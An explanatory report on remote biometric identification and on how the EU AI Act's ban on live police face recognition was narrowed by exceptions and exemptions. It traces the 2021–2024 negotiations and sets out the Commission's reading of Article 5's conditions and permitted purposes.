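# How exceptions and repeals weaken bans on specific AI uses

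## Remote biometric identification and what a ban on it means

Remote biometric identification (RBI) identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Police use it to look for suspects and missing people. Since 2019, several American cities and the European Union have passed laws against some of its uses. Most of these bans turned out weaker than their first supporters wanted, because legislators added exceptions or later repealed them, and police found lawful ways to get much the same result. Judging how much a ban was weakened requires knowing what it forbade, which is easier to understand with some knowledge of how the technology works.

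### How a face recognition system works

RBI usually identifies people by their faces, but it can also use voice or gait. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides a face recognition program into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector finds a face in a picture, then turns, centres and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels, which is too small to show pores or single hairs. The feature extractor, a neural network trained on large numbers of labelled photographs, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called a template. Training makes templates of the same person similar and those of different people dissimilar, so that lighting, age and the angle of the head matter as little as possible. The comparator computes a similarity score for two templates, usually from the distance between them.

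Developers choose their own scales for that score. Many run from 0 to 1, but the National Academies mention one that runs to 19,000. Even on a 0-to-1 scale, a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the two faces belong to one person. So somebody has to pick a threshold, the score above which two faces count as a match. A high threshold produces fewer matches with strangers but misses more of the right people.

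A test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) showed how much face recognition results depend on the match threshold. Amazon's Rekognition program matched 28 members of Congress with police photographs of other people. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 policy report from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the dispute that followed. The ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, and Amazon objected that its documentation recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU replied that a product with such a default and so little guidance was itself dangerous.

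When police search a crowd, the system compares faces in a video stream with a watchlist, the database of faces it searches for. A score above the threshold sets off an alert. An officer then looks at the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person, a step that the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official glossary for police in England and Wales, calls adjudication. If there is no match, British systems delete the passer-by's biometric data at once, according to a Home Office factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

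The human check catches some errors, but it is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. As the Federation of American Scientists notes, the software is often better than people at identifying faces, and it makes its mistakes on difficult faces, where a reviewer may do no better.

### Verification, identification and the moment of the search

Most people encounter face recognition as verification. An airport e-gate, for example, compares a traveller's face with the passport picture to check that the traveller is the person named in the passport. Identification compares one face with many to find out who the person is. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which explain the bans in the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, put verification outside the ban on remote biometric identification (RBI).

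Some identification also falls outside a ban on remote biometric identification because it is not remote. For example, a power plant may check faces at its entrance against a database of permitted staff, who knowingly step up to the camera. Identification by cameras on the walls of a metro station is remote even if a sign tells passengers about them, because on the Commission's reading people take an active part only if they consciously step in front of the camera.

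The other distinction is between live and retrospective identification. Live identification, which the AI Act calls "real-time", happens as people pass the camera. Retrospective identification, which the Act calls "post", is done later on recorded images. In the Commission's example of a concert, a system that screens visitors as they arrive is live. If the organisers only film the visitors, and the police run the film through the software after an incident, the search is retrospective. The equipment may be the same in both cases. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a delay as significant once the person has probably left the place.

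The two kinds of search also go wrong in different ways. A live system needs a similarity threshold, or it would raise an alert for everyone. The National Academies explain that police usually search without one in criminal investigations. The software returns a ranked list of the most similar faces whether or not the right person is in the database, and an investigator has to reject the wrong ones. False matches arise mainly when the right person is missing from the database.

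The public may care less than legislators do about whether a search is live or retrospective. Kieslich and Lünich (2024), in *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification*, surveyed 983 German citizens and found that support for regulation did not depend on this distinction. Their respondents came from a volunteer panel and do not represent the whole population.

### What an alert is worth

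In a hypothetical deployment, cameras scan 100,000 people, 20 of whom are on the watchlist. The system detects 90% of those 20 and raises a false alert for 0.1% of the others. The College of Policing uses the same two rates to illustrate its definitions, and its *Key performance metrics* (2022) gives 0.1% as the highest false alert rate a force should accept in most scenarios.

Suppose 100,000 people pass the system and 20 of them are on the watchlist. If the system detects 90% of the people on the watchlist and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it finds 18 of the 20 and produces about 100 false alerts. Only about 15% of its roughly 118 alerts are correct. In general, if *n* people pass, *w* of them are on the watchlist, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alert rate, the share of alerts that are correct is *dw* / (*dw* + *f*(*n* − *w*)).

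| People on the watchlist who pass | False alert rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 18 | about 100 | about 15% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 18 | about 10 | about 64% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 180 | about 100 | about 64% |

The last row shows an effect that people tend to overlook. Having ten times as many wanted people in the crowd improves the result as much as a tenfold cut in false alerts. Having fewer makes the result worse, even when the false alert rate is tiny. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London railway stations and got a single alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a notice from the British campaign group Big Brother Watch.

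Actual false alert rates can be far below those in the example. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year. At that rate, the hypothetical crowd would produce less than one false alert.

### Reasons for a ban and reasons for police use

Errors are the easiest objection to document. By March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States after a mistaken face match, most of them of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail because software had matched him with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police arrested him without other evidence to support the match, so they were also at fault.

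False matches are also more common for some groups than for others. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests these programs, found that among the ten best, false matches were on average about 23 times as frequent for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. How far such ratios apply on the street is disputed. The chief scientist of one leading vendor told the Federation that in practice racial groups differ by a factor of about 1.5. The Home Office cites an independent test of the live system used in London and South Wales, which found no statistically significant differences at the settings police use, though the same laboratory did find some in the software for retrospective searches.

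The case for banning facial recognition because it makes mistakes weakens as accuracy improves, and accuracy has improved a great deal. In NIST's tests, the error rate for searches of police photographs fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. Over the same years, the share of London's live facial recognition alerts that were false fell from 87.5% to 0.56%, as the South West Londoner reported from deployment records. A council that banned the technology because of its mistakes will sooner or later have to answer a police chief who can point to good test results. Mistakes still matter, because better systems spread to more places and can produce more mistakes in total, but they become a reason for testing and limits and a weaker reason for a ban.

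The objection to mass surveillance applies even when face recognition is accurate. Jay Stanley of the ACLU said that the technology, "accurate or not", makes it possible to watch people persistently and without suspicion (Common Dreams, 2019). Negri, Hupont and Gomez (2024) similarly argue in *Face Recognition* that even an almost perfectly accurate and fair system has to process the face of everyone who walks by. People lose the ordinary anonymity of a street, where strangers who see them cannot look them up.

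The Commission also says that a feeling of constant surveillance may keep people away from demonstrations. The size of this effect is uncertain because it is hard to count the people who stayed at home. More accurate software does not reduce it, because a protester who fears being recognised has more reason to worry about a camera that rarely fails.

However, police have also used remote biometric identification to find missing people and identify suspects. According to the Home Office, South Wales Police used live cameras to identify a missing 14-year-old girl at risk of sexual exploitation, and police identified 127 suspects from recordings after the riots of August 2024. Police in New Delhi used the technology to identify almost 3,000 missing children, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement*,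 Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas (2023) object to a total ban on the grounds that it would take away a means of finding missing minors and preventing terrorist attacks.

These cases show that the technology can find people, but not how many of them the police would have found without it. In December 2025 the Home Office was still evaluating the technology's effect on crime.

Negri and colleagues propose to settle the conflict separately for each deployment, by weighing the loss of privacy against the harm that could follow if the police fail to find the person. The loss of privacy grows with the number of people who pass by and depends on the kind of place. A search for a terrorist in a quiet hall might pass such a test where a search for a pickpocket in a crowded station would not.

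### The vocabulary of bans

A *categorical ban*, which some writers call a bright-line ban, forbids a whole class of conduct without that kind of case-by-case weighing. In 2019, for example, San Francisco, Oakland and two cities in Massachusetts banned their public officials from using face recognition, as The Washington Post reported.

Scope limits and exceptions make most bans narrower than the word suggests. A *scope limit* is wording that keeps some conduct outside the ban. The AI Act's ban on live identification covers only physical spaces open to the public, so it doesn't apply to searching faces on social media. An *exception* expressly allows conduct that the ban would otherwise prohibit, if stated conditions are met. For example, the AI Act lets police use live identification to search for a missing person. Police have to meet the conditions when they rely on an exception, but not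 when their conduct is outside the ban's scope, though other laws may still apply to it.

Each EU member state decides whether its police may use an exception to the ban on live identification. To allow it, the state must pass a *national authorising law*, loosely called a national derogation. Without such a law, its police may not use live identification even to look for an abducted child.

Bans can also have time limits. A *moratorium* is a ban that lasts until a set date, such as a city's ban on live identification until the end of 2030 while it drafts permanent rules. A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. That law may ban a use or permit one, for example by allowing a police trial for two years.

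A *substitute* is a lawful or unpoliced practice that gives much the same result as the banned one. For example, police who are barred from scanning concertgoers as they arrive can film them and run the search that night. The drafters of the AI Act anticipated short delays and counted them as live use, but the ban does not cover a search run after a longer delay.

All of these rules concern use. A *use ban* forbids applying a system in a certain way, while a *capability ban* forbids building or possessing a system that can do a certain thing. The AI Act's rule on live identification is a use ban, because companies may still sell the systems under the Act's rules for high-risk products. A law that made it a crime to develop such software would be a capability ban.

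### Erosion needs a baseline

*Erosion* is the loss of a ban's practical reach after it is proposed or adopted. Whether and how much a ban has eroded depends on the starting point, and the AI Act has several possible ones.

The adopted law looks weak compared with any of the earlier proposals for a ban. In 2020 European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, asked for EU law to prohibit all untargeted biometric processing by police (EDRi, 2022). In June 2021 the EU's data protection bodies recommended a ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, and the European Data Protection Board renewed its call for a ban in certain cases when it published its guidelines for police (EDPB, 2023). The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a ban on live identification with no exceptions for the police.

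The Commission's draft of April 2021 already contained exceptions for victims, grave threats and suspects, as Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas describe. The final law is stricter in one respect, because it lets police look for suspects only when the listed crime carries at least four years in prison, while the draft required three.

The law also looks strong compared with what came before it. European police already had to show that face recognition was necessary and proportionate, but there was no general ban that only a new national law could lift.

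The right baseline depends on the kind of loss. A concession in negotiations is best compared with the draft that preceded it, and a repeal, a national authorising law or a substitute with the ban as adopted. Campaigners' demands show how far a law fell short of their hopes, but failing to meet a demand the legislature never agreed to does not weaken the ban. Prior practice matters most to people in the street, because comparing the law with it shows whether the ban changed anything for them.

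A ban can erode without anyone having made a mistake. An exception for finding abducted children narrows a ban, but many of the ban's supporters would vote for the exception. Similarly, a moratorium that expires on its set date has ended as its text provided, even if those who campaigned for it had hoped that a permanent ban would follow.

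## How the European Union settled on a ban with exceptions

The European Union's ban on live identification had exceptions in the first draft in 2021 and kept them in the 2024 law. In between, the European Parliament voted for a total ban, but the vote only set Parliament's position for negotiations with the governments, and the total ban never became law.

EU laws of this kind begin with a proposal from the European Commission. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, then each adopt their own version. Negotiators from both meet with the Commission in talks called trilogues. The proposal becomes law only if Parliament and Council approve the same text.

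The table below compares the versions. The arrest warrant list in the table comes from a 2002 EU law on handing over suspects between member states. The list covers 32 kinds of serious offence for which a country must surrender the suspect without checking whether the act is also a crime under its own law.

| Version | Whom it bound | Live or retrospective | Permitted purposes | Offences that justify a search for a suspect | Who authorises | National security |
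|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission draft, April 2021 | Law enforcement authorities | Live | Finding victims, averting grave threats, finding suspects | The 32 on the arrest warrant list, with a maximum sentence of at least 3 years | A court or independent authority | Outside the ban |
| Call by the data protection bodies, June 2021 | Everyone | Both | None | None | Nobody | – |
| Council position, December 2022 | Law enforcement authorities and those acting for them | Live | Victims, threats, suspects | The same, plus any offence with a maximum of at least 5 years under national law | A court or independent authority | Outside the whole Act |
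| Parliament position, June 2023 | Everyone | Both | Live: none. Retrospective: police searches linked to a serious crime already committed | Live: none. Retrospective: serious crimes listed in the EU treaty | Live: nobody. Retrospective: a court | Only military systems outside the Act |
| Final text, agreed December 2023, adopted 2024 | Law enforcement authorities and those acting for them | Live; retrospective use is high-risk but lawful | Victims and missing people, threats, suspects | 16 listed offences, with a maximum of at least 4 years | A court or independent authority, under a national authorising law | Outside the whole Act |

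### A draft with exceptions

The Commission published its draft on 21 April 2021. Under the draft, a court or independent authority had to approve each use of live identification in advance, or afterwards in an emergency. Each government could allow all, some or none of the uses the draft permitted.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded by requesting a moratorium. In June, it joined the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, in recommending a general ban. Their proposal went much further than the draft because it also covered private companies and recorded images. The Commission did not change its draft, according to *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement*.

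Some governments instead wanted a separate law on AI in policing, and they asked for one at a meeting of justice and interior ministers that June. They argued that police work is special and that the EU already had separate data protection rules for it. Too few other governments agreed, so police powers stayed in the same bill as the rules for companies. Negotiators could later trade one against the other.

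The Commission explained its draft to officials from the member states on 7 September 2021. The slides for that meeting, *AI Act proposal* (Gross, 2021), listed three "absolute" prohibitions, which had no exceptions. They covered harmful subliminal manipulation, the harmful exploitation of children, old people or disabled people, and social scoring by public authorities (rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour). Live identification was the one "prohibited practice with exceptions". The absolute bans applied to selling a system as well as using it, while the ban on live identification covered only use by law enforcement authorities.

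The absolute bans were also narrow, because of how the Commission defined the conduct. The ban on manipulation covered a system only if it used techniques that people cannot perceive, was intended to distort their behaviour, and caused or was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. A ban defined that tightly has little need for exceptions. Live identification is harder to define tightly, because police may use the same cameras and software on the same crowd to look for a kidnapped child or a demonstrator.

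Gross also gave examples of what the ban left out. Police could still run recorded footage through the software, as they had after the G20 summit in Hamburg. The Danish football club Brøndby could keep scanning fans' faces outside its stadium to identify those it had barred. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas ask why the Commission seemed to trust companies more than the police. Part of an answer is in Gross's slides. The EU's general data protection law already forbids biometric identification in principle, with limited exceptions, but it does not apply to police work, where a separate directive allows biometric identification if EU or national law authorises it.

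### The governments' version

The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022. It extended the draft's ban to private bodies acting on behalf of the police, but it also widened the exception for suspects. Police could search for people suspected of offences outside the arrest warrant list if those offences carried a maximum sentence of at least five years under national law.

Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas, who favour police use, judge that the Council did not depart meaningfully from the Commission's draft. But EDRi argues in *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) that the governments expanded the exceptions and weakened the safeguards. EDRi has the better argument on the offences, because the Council's wording would have let a government widen the exception by raising a penalty in its own criminal code.

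Although the Council's vote was unanimous, EDRi reports that Austria and Germany openly disagreed with the wide use of biometric surveillance that the Council proposed.

### Parliament's vote for a total ban

Two parliamentary committees adopted a draft position in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, according to the European Parliament press release *AI Act*. The draft removed all the exceptions for live identification and extended the ban to private users. It also banned retrospective identification, except by police who had a court's permission and were investigating a serious crime.

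That last exception was a concession to the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in Parliament. The EPP had lost a committee vote on allowing live identification. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act'* describes how the EPP then surprised the other groups by reopening the matter before the full Parliament voted. Its amendments would have let police use live identification to search for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and find criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant.

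Geoffroy Didier, a French EPP member, accused the other groups of putting ideology before children's safety. His Dutch colleague Jeroen Lenaers called the Commission's targeted exceptions balanced. On the other side, the Bulgarian socialist Petar Vitanov said that people who want to hide will manage to, and innocent people will suffer. Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led Parliament's work on the Act, pointed out that police could still search recordings after a serious crime.

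The most far-reaching objection to the exceptions came from Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament. In *Historic vote* (2023), he argues that they would in effect remove the ban, because many people are always wanted on a warrant and the system has to scan everybody to find even one of them. Whether he is right depends on how strictly courts handle requests. The Commission's draft required limits on time and place, which a judge could enforce by refusing a permanent network of cameras, but a judge who kept renewing short permits would end up allowing one.

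Members voted on 14 June 2023. The vote counts below for behavioural surveillance come from Breyer. The other counts come from *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, a Euronews report by Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso.

| Subject of the vote | For | Against | Abstentions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification: the committees' ban without exceptions (probably) | 335 | 235 | Not reported | Adopted |
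| EPP recital on the benefits of live identification | 233 | 327 | Not reported | Rejected |
| Additional ban on automated surveillance of behaviour | 277 | 306 | 38 | Rejected |
| Parliament's position on the whole Act | 499 | 28 | 93 | Adopted |

Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso link the 335 votes in the first line to both the ban and the defeat of the EPP's amendment, without making clear which text members were voting on. The 335 must have sided with the ban, since an EPP amendment with that many votes would have passed. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists a separate vote that day on amendments 220 to 223, which concern the paragraph on live identification. The count most likely comes from that vote.

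EDRi puts the majorities in the separate votes on biometrics between 38 and 94, but the 335 to 235 vote had a majority of 100. The 94 was the margin of defeat for the EPP's recital, a statement of reasons in the preamble. Even with a majority of 100, about 59% of those voting for or against supported the total ban, far less than the support for the Act as a whole.

According to the official minutes (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023), members approved the amendments and then sent the file back to the committees for negotiations with the Council, so the vote did not complete Parliament's first reading. The first trilogue began the same evening.

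### What the governments wanted

The journalism group Investigate Europe later obtained records of what the governments had told one another in private. Its article *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) drew on more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors and on interviews with people who took part in the negotiations.

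France's main concern was national security. The Commission's draft had exempted military systems from the Act, and France wanted the exemption to cover every authority acting for national security. Its representative told the other ambassadors in November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting.

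A second dispute was over which crimes would allow police to use live identification. In late November 2023 France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary asked for a longer list. Greece, where many migrants enter the EU, wanted prisons and border zones expressly excluded from any ban.

The governments gave reasons for their demands. France wrote that police needed to be able to search for people by signs of a religious belief or political opinion, such as a badge, when those people were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. It also argued that if the rules were too strict, companies might move to regions where fundamental rights play no role. Denmark's ambassador said any ban had to be proportionate and should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. Spain called predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime, an important tool.

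The minutes are good evidence of what the governments asked for, but weaker evidence that France and its allies created the exceptions, because the Commission's draft already included the three main ones before these meetings. Bargaining over legislation is also the Council's ordinary job, although it did much of this bargaining in private.

France's clearest success was the national security exemption, which also covers private companies working for the state. A source in Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that this was one of the toughest battles and Parliament lost it. But the exemption changed less for live identification than their article suggests. Gross's 2021 slides already defined law enforcement to exclude national security, which put such uses outside the ban. The exemption mattered more for the rest of the Act, because it also freed security agencies from duties such as registering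 high-risk systems.

Maggiore and colleagues warn that police could now freely watch climate protests by citing national security. Lawyers they interviewed disagreed about the danger. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou of the University of Amsterdam said that the EU's highest court interprets the national security exception very narrowly and expects a state to justify its use. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expected the exemptions to have little effect because national constitutions still protect people. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussels, was less reassured, saying that oversight mostly begins after a violation and that the people affected are often in no position to complain.

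### The bargain of December 2023

By November 2023, four rounds of trilogues had produced no agreement on the banned practices. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, was negotiating on behalf of the member states' governments. On 24 November it sent them a note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023), asking how much it could concede in the last round.

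The Spanish presidency acknowledged the member states' "very limited flexibilities" on the bans and proposed to accept only some of Parliament's additions. It would accept a ban on the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security cameras, which companies use to build face databases. It would accept a ban on emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, and narrow bans on sorting people by sensitive characteristics and on predicting individual crimes. The remaining practices, including retrospective identification, would be classed as high-risk and therefore lawful under conditions.

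Instead of a total ban on live identification, Spain offered safeguards such as monitoring, oversight and some reporting to the EU. It also considered it "absolutely necessary" to concede to Parliament some form of fundamental rights impact assessment, but proposed a light version. In such an assessment, the user of a high-risk system examines whom it might harm before using it. Police would have to register their high-risk systems, but in a database closed to the public.

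Parliament also wanted a judge to approve any use of a high-risk system that had skipped the normal safety checks for reasons of public security, but Spain reported that the Council could not accept this. Parliament, in turn, seemed unable to accept the Council's wording on national security. Spain had explored a move towards Parliament as early as September, when it asked the governments, in another Council of the European Union note titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), to consider a minor change based on a recent law about data. In November, Spain proposed splitting the national security clause in two. The final Act still exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

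The last trilogue began on 6 December. An official who was in the room told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators were exhausted when they reached the banned practices at six in the morning, after a night of talks. The official considered it a success that an independent national authority would have to authorise every product, but for live identification the Act requires authorisation of each use.

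The final text follows the Spanish offer closely. In exchange for giving up the total ban, Parliament got the ban on scraping images for face databases, the partial bans on the other technologies, the impact assessment and the registration duty. It also got tighter conditions than the Commission had proposed for live identification of passers-by, but most of what it won concerned other practices.

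### Fewer offences, but the same crowd

The list of offences is the easiest of the tighter conditions to measure. The Commission's draft used all 32 offences on the arrest warrant list, and Annex II of the final Act keeps 16 of them. The dropped offences include fraud, corruption, money laundering, computer crime, forgery, trafficking in stolen vehicles and arson. Terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping and human trafficking remain. The final Act also raised the required maximum sentence by a year and removed the Council's extra category of offences.

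This change narrowed an exception, which made the ban stronger than in the first draft, despite some governments' requests for more offences. According to the Act's preamble, the reason was that live identification is likely to be much more necessary for some of the 32 offences than for others. That is sensible, since the list's drafters wrote it to speed the handover of suspects and were not thinking about cameras.

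EDRi had complained that the Commission's draft would allow face recognition cameras on every street to look for smugglers of exotic plants. The shorter list of 16 offences still includes environmental crime, so such a search remains conceivable where national law punishes the smuggling severely enough. Breyer's objection also still applies, because a shorter watchlist does not reduce the number of people scanned.

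Other exceptions became narrower in some ways and broader in others. The draft allowed searches for potential victims of any crime, including missing children. The final text limits this to victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, but adds missing people of any age. Greece got much of what it had wanted, because under the preamble, prisons and border control areas are not publicly accessible spaces.

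### Why the governments had the stronger hand

If the talks had failed, police would have kept their existing powers, so governments that wanted to use live identification did not need a quick deal. Parliament would have lost the whole Act, including the bans it had won and the rules for companies and general-purpose AI models.

The Commission's draft also helped the governments, because it let them present exceptions as the starting point and a total ban as the departure from it. The Commission, which took part in the negotiations, had never given up its exceptions. Parliament was divided, and the EPP, whose votes would help to pass any final deal, had campaigned for nearly the same exceptions only months before.

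Time pressure affected both sides. Parliament's lead negotiators wanted an agreement before the European elections in June 2024. Maggiore and colleagues report that Spain was also in a hurry, because it expected far-right gains in those elections and because Hungary was to take over the Council presidency soon afterwards. This may explain why the governments conceded as much as they did on the impact assessment and the list of offences. But they did not give up live identification, where they had the least to lose if the talks failed.

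Parliament approved the negotiated text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* breaks the vote down by political group. The socialists, whose group had defended the total ban, voted for the Act by 129 to 0 with one abstention, and the Greens by 58 to 6. Only the Left group mostly opposed it, with 21 of its 29 voting members against. The vote shows that most of the ban's former supporters preferred a law with exceptions to no law, but because it was on the whole Act, it does not show how many members had come to favour the exceptions. The Council approved the Act in May 2024.

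## What Article 5 of the AI Act forbids and what it permits

The ban on live identification is in Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act and took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published guidelines that apply it to football matches, festivals and shopping malls. Courts need not follow these guidelines, and the Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

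The European Parliament and Council have since amended Article 5 once. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It did not change the wording on live identification.

### Six conditions that must all hold

The ban applies only if all five conditions listed in *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, are met: somebody uses a system, it identifies people remotely, it does so live, the place is open to the public, and the purpose is law enforcement. Otherwise, the system usually falls under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which permit its use if it meets other requirements.

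The ban on real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces applies only to use, so a European company may even export the software to a government abroad. The other seven bans in the original Article 5 also cover putting a system on the market. *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the bans with the matching parts of the preamble.

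Police may also install cameras that can recognise faces. The Commission describes a city that puts them at places of worship, doctors' offices and venues popular with LGBT+ people. The city breaks the ban only when it starts to identify people indiscriminately. A breach is hard to notice because a camera looks the same whether or not the facial recognition software is running. But a ban on installation would have made the exceptions almost useless, since police cannot equip a railway station in the hour after a kidnapping.

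Software that detects objects or follows the movement of a crowd does not identify anyone. In one of the Commission's examples, the ban on live biometric identification allows police to use software to screen football fans for signs of aggression, but police break the ban if an alarm from that software triggers a live search for known hooligans. The Commission also thinks that following a suspect from place to place can count as identification, because the Act mentions locating suspects.

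A camera that people knowingly step up to is not remote, so it stays outside the ban even if the system then does more than they expected. For example, if somebody is refused entry at a nuclear plant's entrance camera, the system may then compare their face with a watchlist of terrorists. But a police body camera that films hundreds of demonstrators is remote, even though the officer wearing it stands among them.

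**Live operation.** The Act does not define how long a search must be delayed to fall outside the ban. The Commission says that an officer who secretly takes a single photograph of somebody with a phone and searches a database at once may be breaking the ban, depending on the circumstances. In an open identity check, however, the preamble allows police, border and asylum authorities to use databases to identify a person in front of them who refuses to give a name or cannot give one. The Act requires no prior authorisation for this.

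A **publicly accessible space** is any physical place that an undetermined number of people can enter, whoever owns it and whether or not they need a ticket. A trade fair for the over-50s counts, and so does the street leading to a border post. A workplace that staff enter with a badge normally does not. A park inside a gated estate can be public during its opening hours and private at night. The definition is broad, so few of the places where police would want to search a crowd fall outside the ban.

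The **law enforcement** condition excludes much more from the ban. It covers preventing, investigating and prosecuting crimes, executing penalties and protecting against threats to public security, but only when law enforcement authorities or others acting on their behalf do so. The Commission considers that a company acts on behalf of the police if they instruct it on all major aspects of the work and supervise it. A shopping mall may therefore look for shoplifters on its own account without breaching the ban, but the same search is illegal if the police entrust it to the mall.

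Private operators still have to comply with data protection law, which can be stricter than the ban. The Dutch data protection authority formally warned a supermarket that used live face recognition against shoplifters. A French court found that a trial of face recognition at the entrances of two schools was neither necessary nor proportionate, since the schools could have used badges.

### The exclusion of national security, defence and the military

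Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the whole Act when a public body or contractor uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so there was a constitutional reason for the exclusion as well as the political pressure described above.

The exemption for military, defence and national security covers only AI systems used exclusively for those purposes. According to the preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act applies if anyone uses such a system for law enforcement or public security, even temporarily. Police who borrow an intelligence service's cameras to find a drug dealer would therefore need the same authorisation as they would to use their own.

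Public security, which the Act covers, is hard to distinguish from national security, which it does not cover. Terrorism falls under both. The Act allows police to use live identification against the threat of a terrorist attack, and the Commission traces the wording of that exception to Court of Justice rulings on measures that protect national security. A government facing such a threat could use live identification in a police operation, with a judge's permission, or in a national security operation, where none of the Act's safeguards apply.

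Three months before the ban took effect, Hojsík, Ódor and other members of the European Parliament asked the Commission, in *Clarification of Article 5 of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), how it would stop governments from using national security claims to avoid the safeguards. Their example was a system outside schools that looks for people who behave suspiciously. Such a system might escape the ban even without a national security claim, because software that only flags odd behaviour does not identify anyone.

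### The three permitted purposes

Police may use live identification only if it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes and their national law allows its use for that purpose.

Police may search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. If a kidnapper is probably moving a child by car, the Commission expects the police to define the area and duration of the search. Searches for missing adults are harder to justify because adults have a right to disappear. A suicide note, a mental illness or belongings left behind may justify a search, but absence alone may not.

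In some countries, the search for a missing vulnerable person is an administrative matter if nobody suspects a crime. The search then has no law enforcement purpose, so it falls under general data protection law instead of the ban. As a result, the Act's authorisation procedure protects passers-by when police look for a kidnapped child, but perhaps not when the authorities look for a confused pensioner.

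**Threats.** The second purpose is to prevent a threat to life or physical safety that is specific, substantial and imminent. The Commission takes "specific" to mean concrete and clearly defined, "substantial" to mean a risk of serious injury, and "imminent" to mean that the harm could happen at any moment. A tip that a former student is about to attack his university with a known weapon would qualify. The threat can be unintentional, and it can come from the failure of a power plant or water supply that lives depend on.

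The test is looser for terrorist attacks because the threat may be "genuine and foreseeable" without being imminent, but police still need concrete signs of an attack. A raised national alert level is not decisive, because the Commission interprets the phrase as a concept of EU law, independent of national definitions.

**Suspects and convicted offenders.** The third purpose is to find people suspected of certain crimes, or convicted of them and still due to serve a sentence. The crime must pass two tests: it must be on the list in Annex II, and its maximum sentence in the country concerned must be at least four years. The 16 entries on the list are:

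- terrorism
- murder and grievous bodily injury
- rape
- kidnapping, illegal restraint and hostage-taking
- human trafficking
- sexual exploitation of children and child pornography
- trade in human organs or tissue
- drug trafficking
- trafficking in weapons, munitions or explosives
- trafficking in nuclear or radioactive materials
- robbery, if it is organised or armed
- hijacking of aircraft or ships
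- sabotage
- environmental crime
- crimes that the International Criminal Court can try
- membership of a criminal organisation involved in any of the above.

A crime that is not listed in Annex II does not qualify, however heavy the sentence it carries. In another of the Commission's examples, police have witness descriptions of a burglar and want to search one neighbourhood for one weekend. The search is narrow and aimed at a particular suspect, but the ban forbids it because burglary is not on the list.

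The four-year test is based on the maximum sentence, so it can cover minor cases of a serious crime. A small-time drug courier who would probably get a few months in prison may still meet the test. The authority that approves the search is left to filter out such cases by asking whether scanning a crowd is proportionate.

### What counts as a targeted search

Under Article 5(2), police may use the system for any of the three purposes only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". How much live identification the exceptions allow depends heavily on what this phrase means.

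The Commission reads this provision strictly. In one of its examples, police set up cameras at the entrances to a city festival and compare everyone with a watchlist of people wanted for drug trafficking and sexual offences. Drug trafficking is listed in Annex II, but the search is illegal because the police are only hoping that someone on the list will turn up. If they have a photograph of one wanted trafficker and reason to believe that he will attend, they may be allowed to look for him. The Commission also rejects a similar deployment at a football stadium, where the watchlist mixes serious criminals with burglars, people of interest to intelligence officers and vulnerable people with mental health problems.

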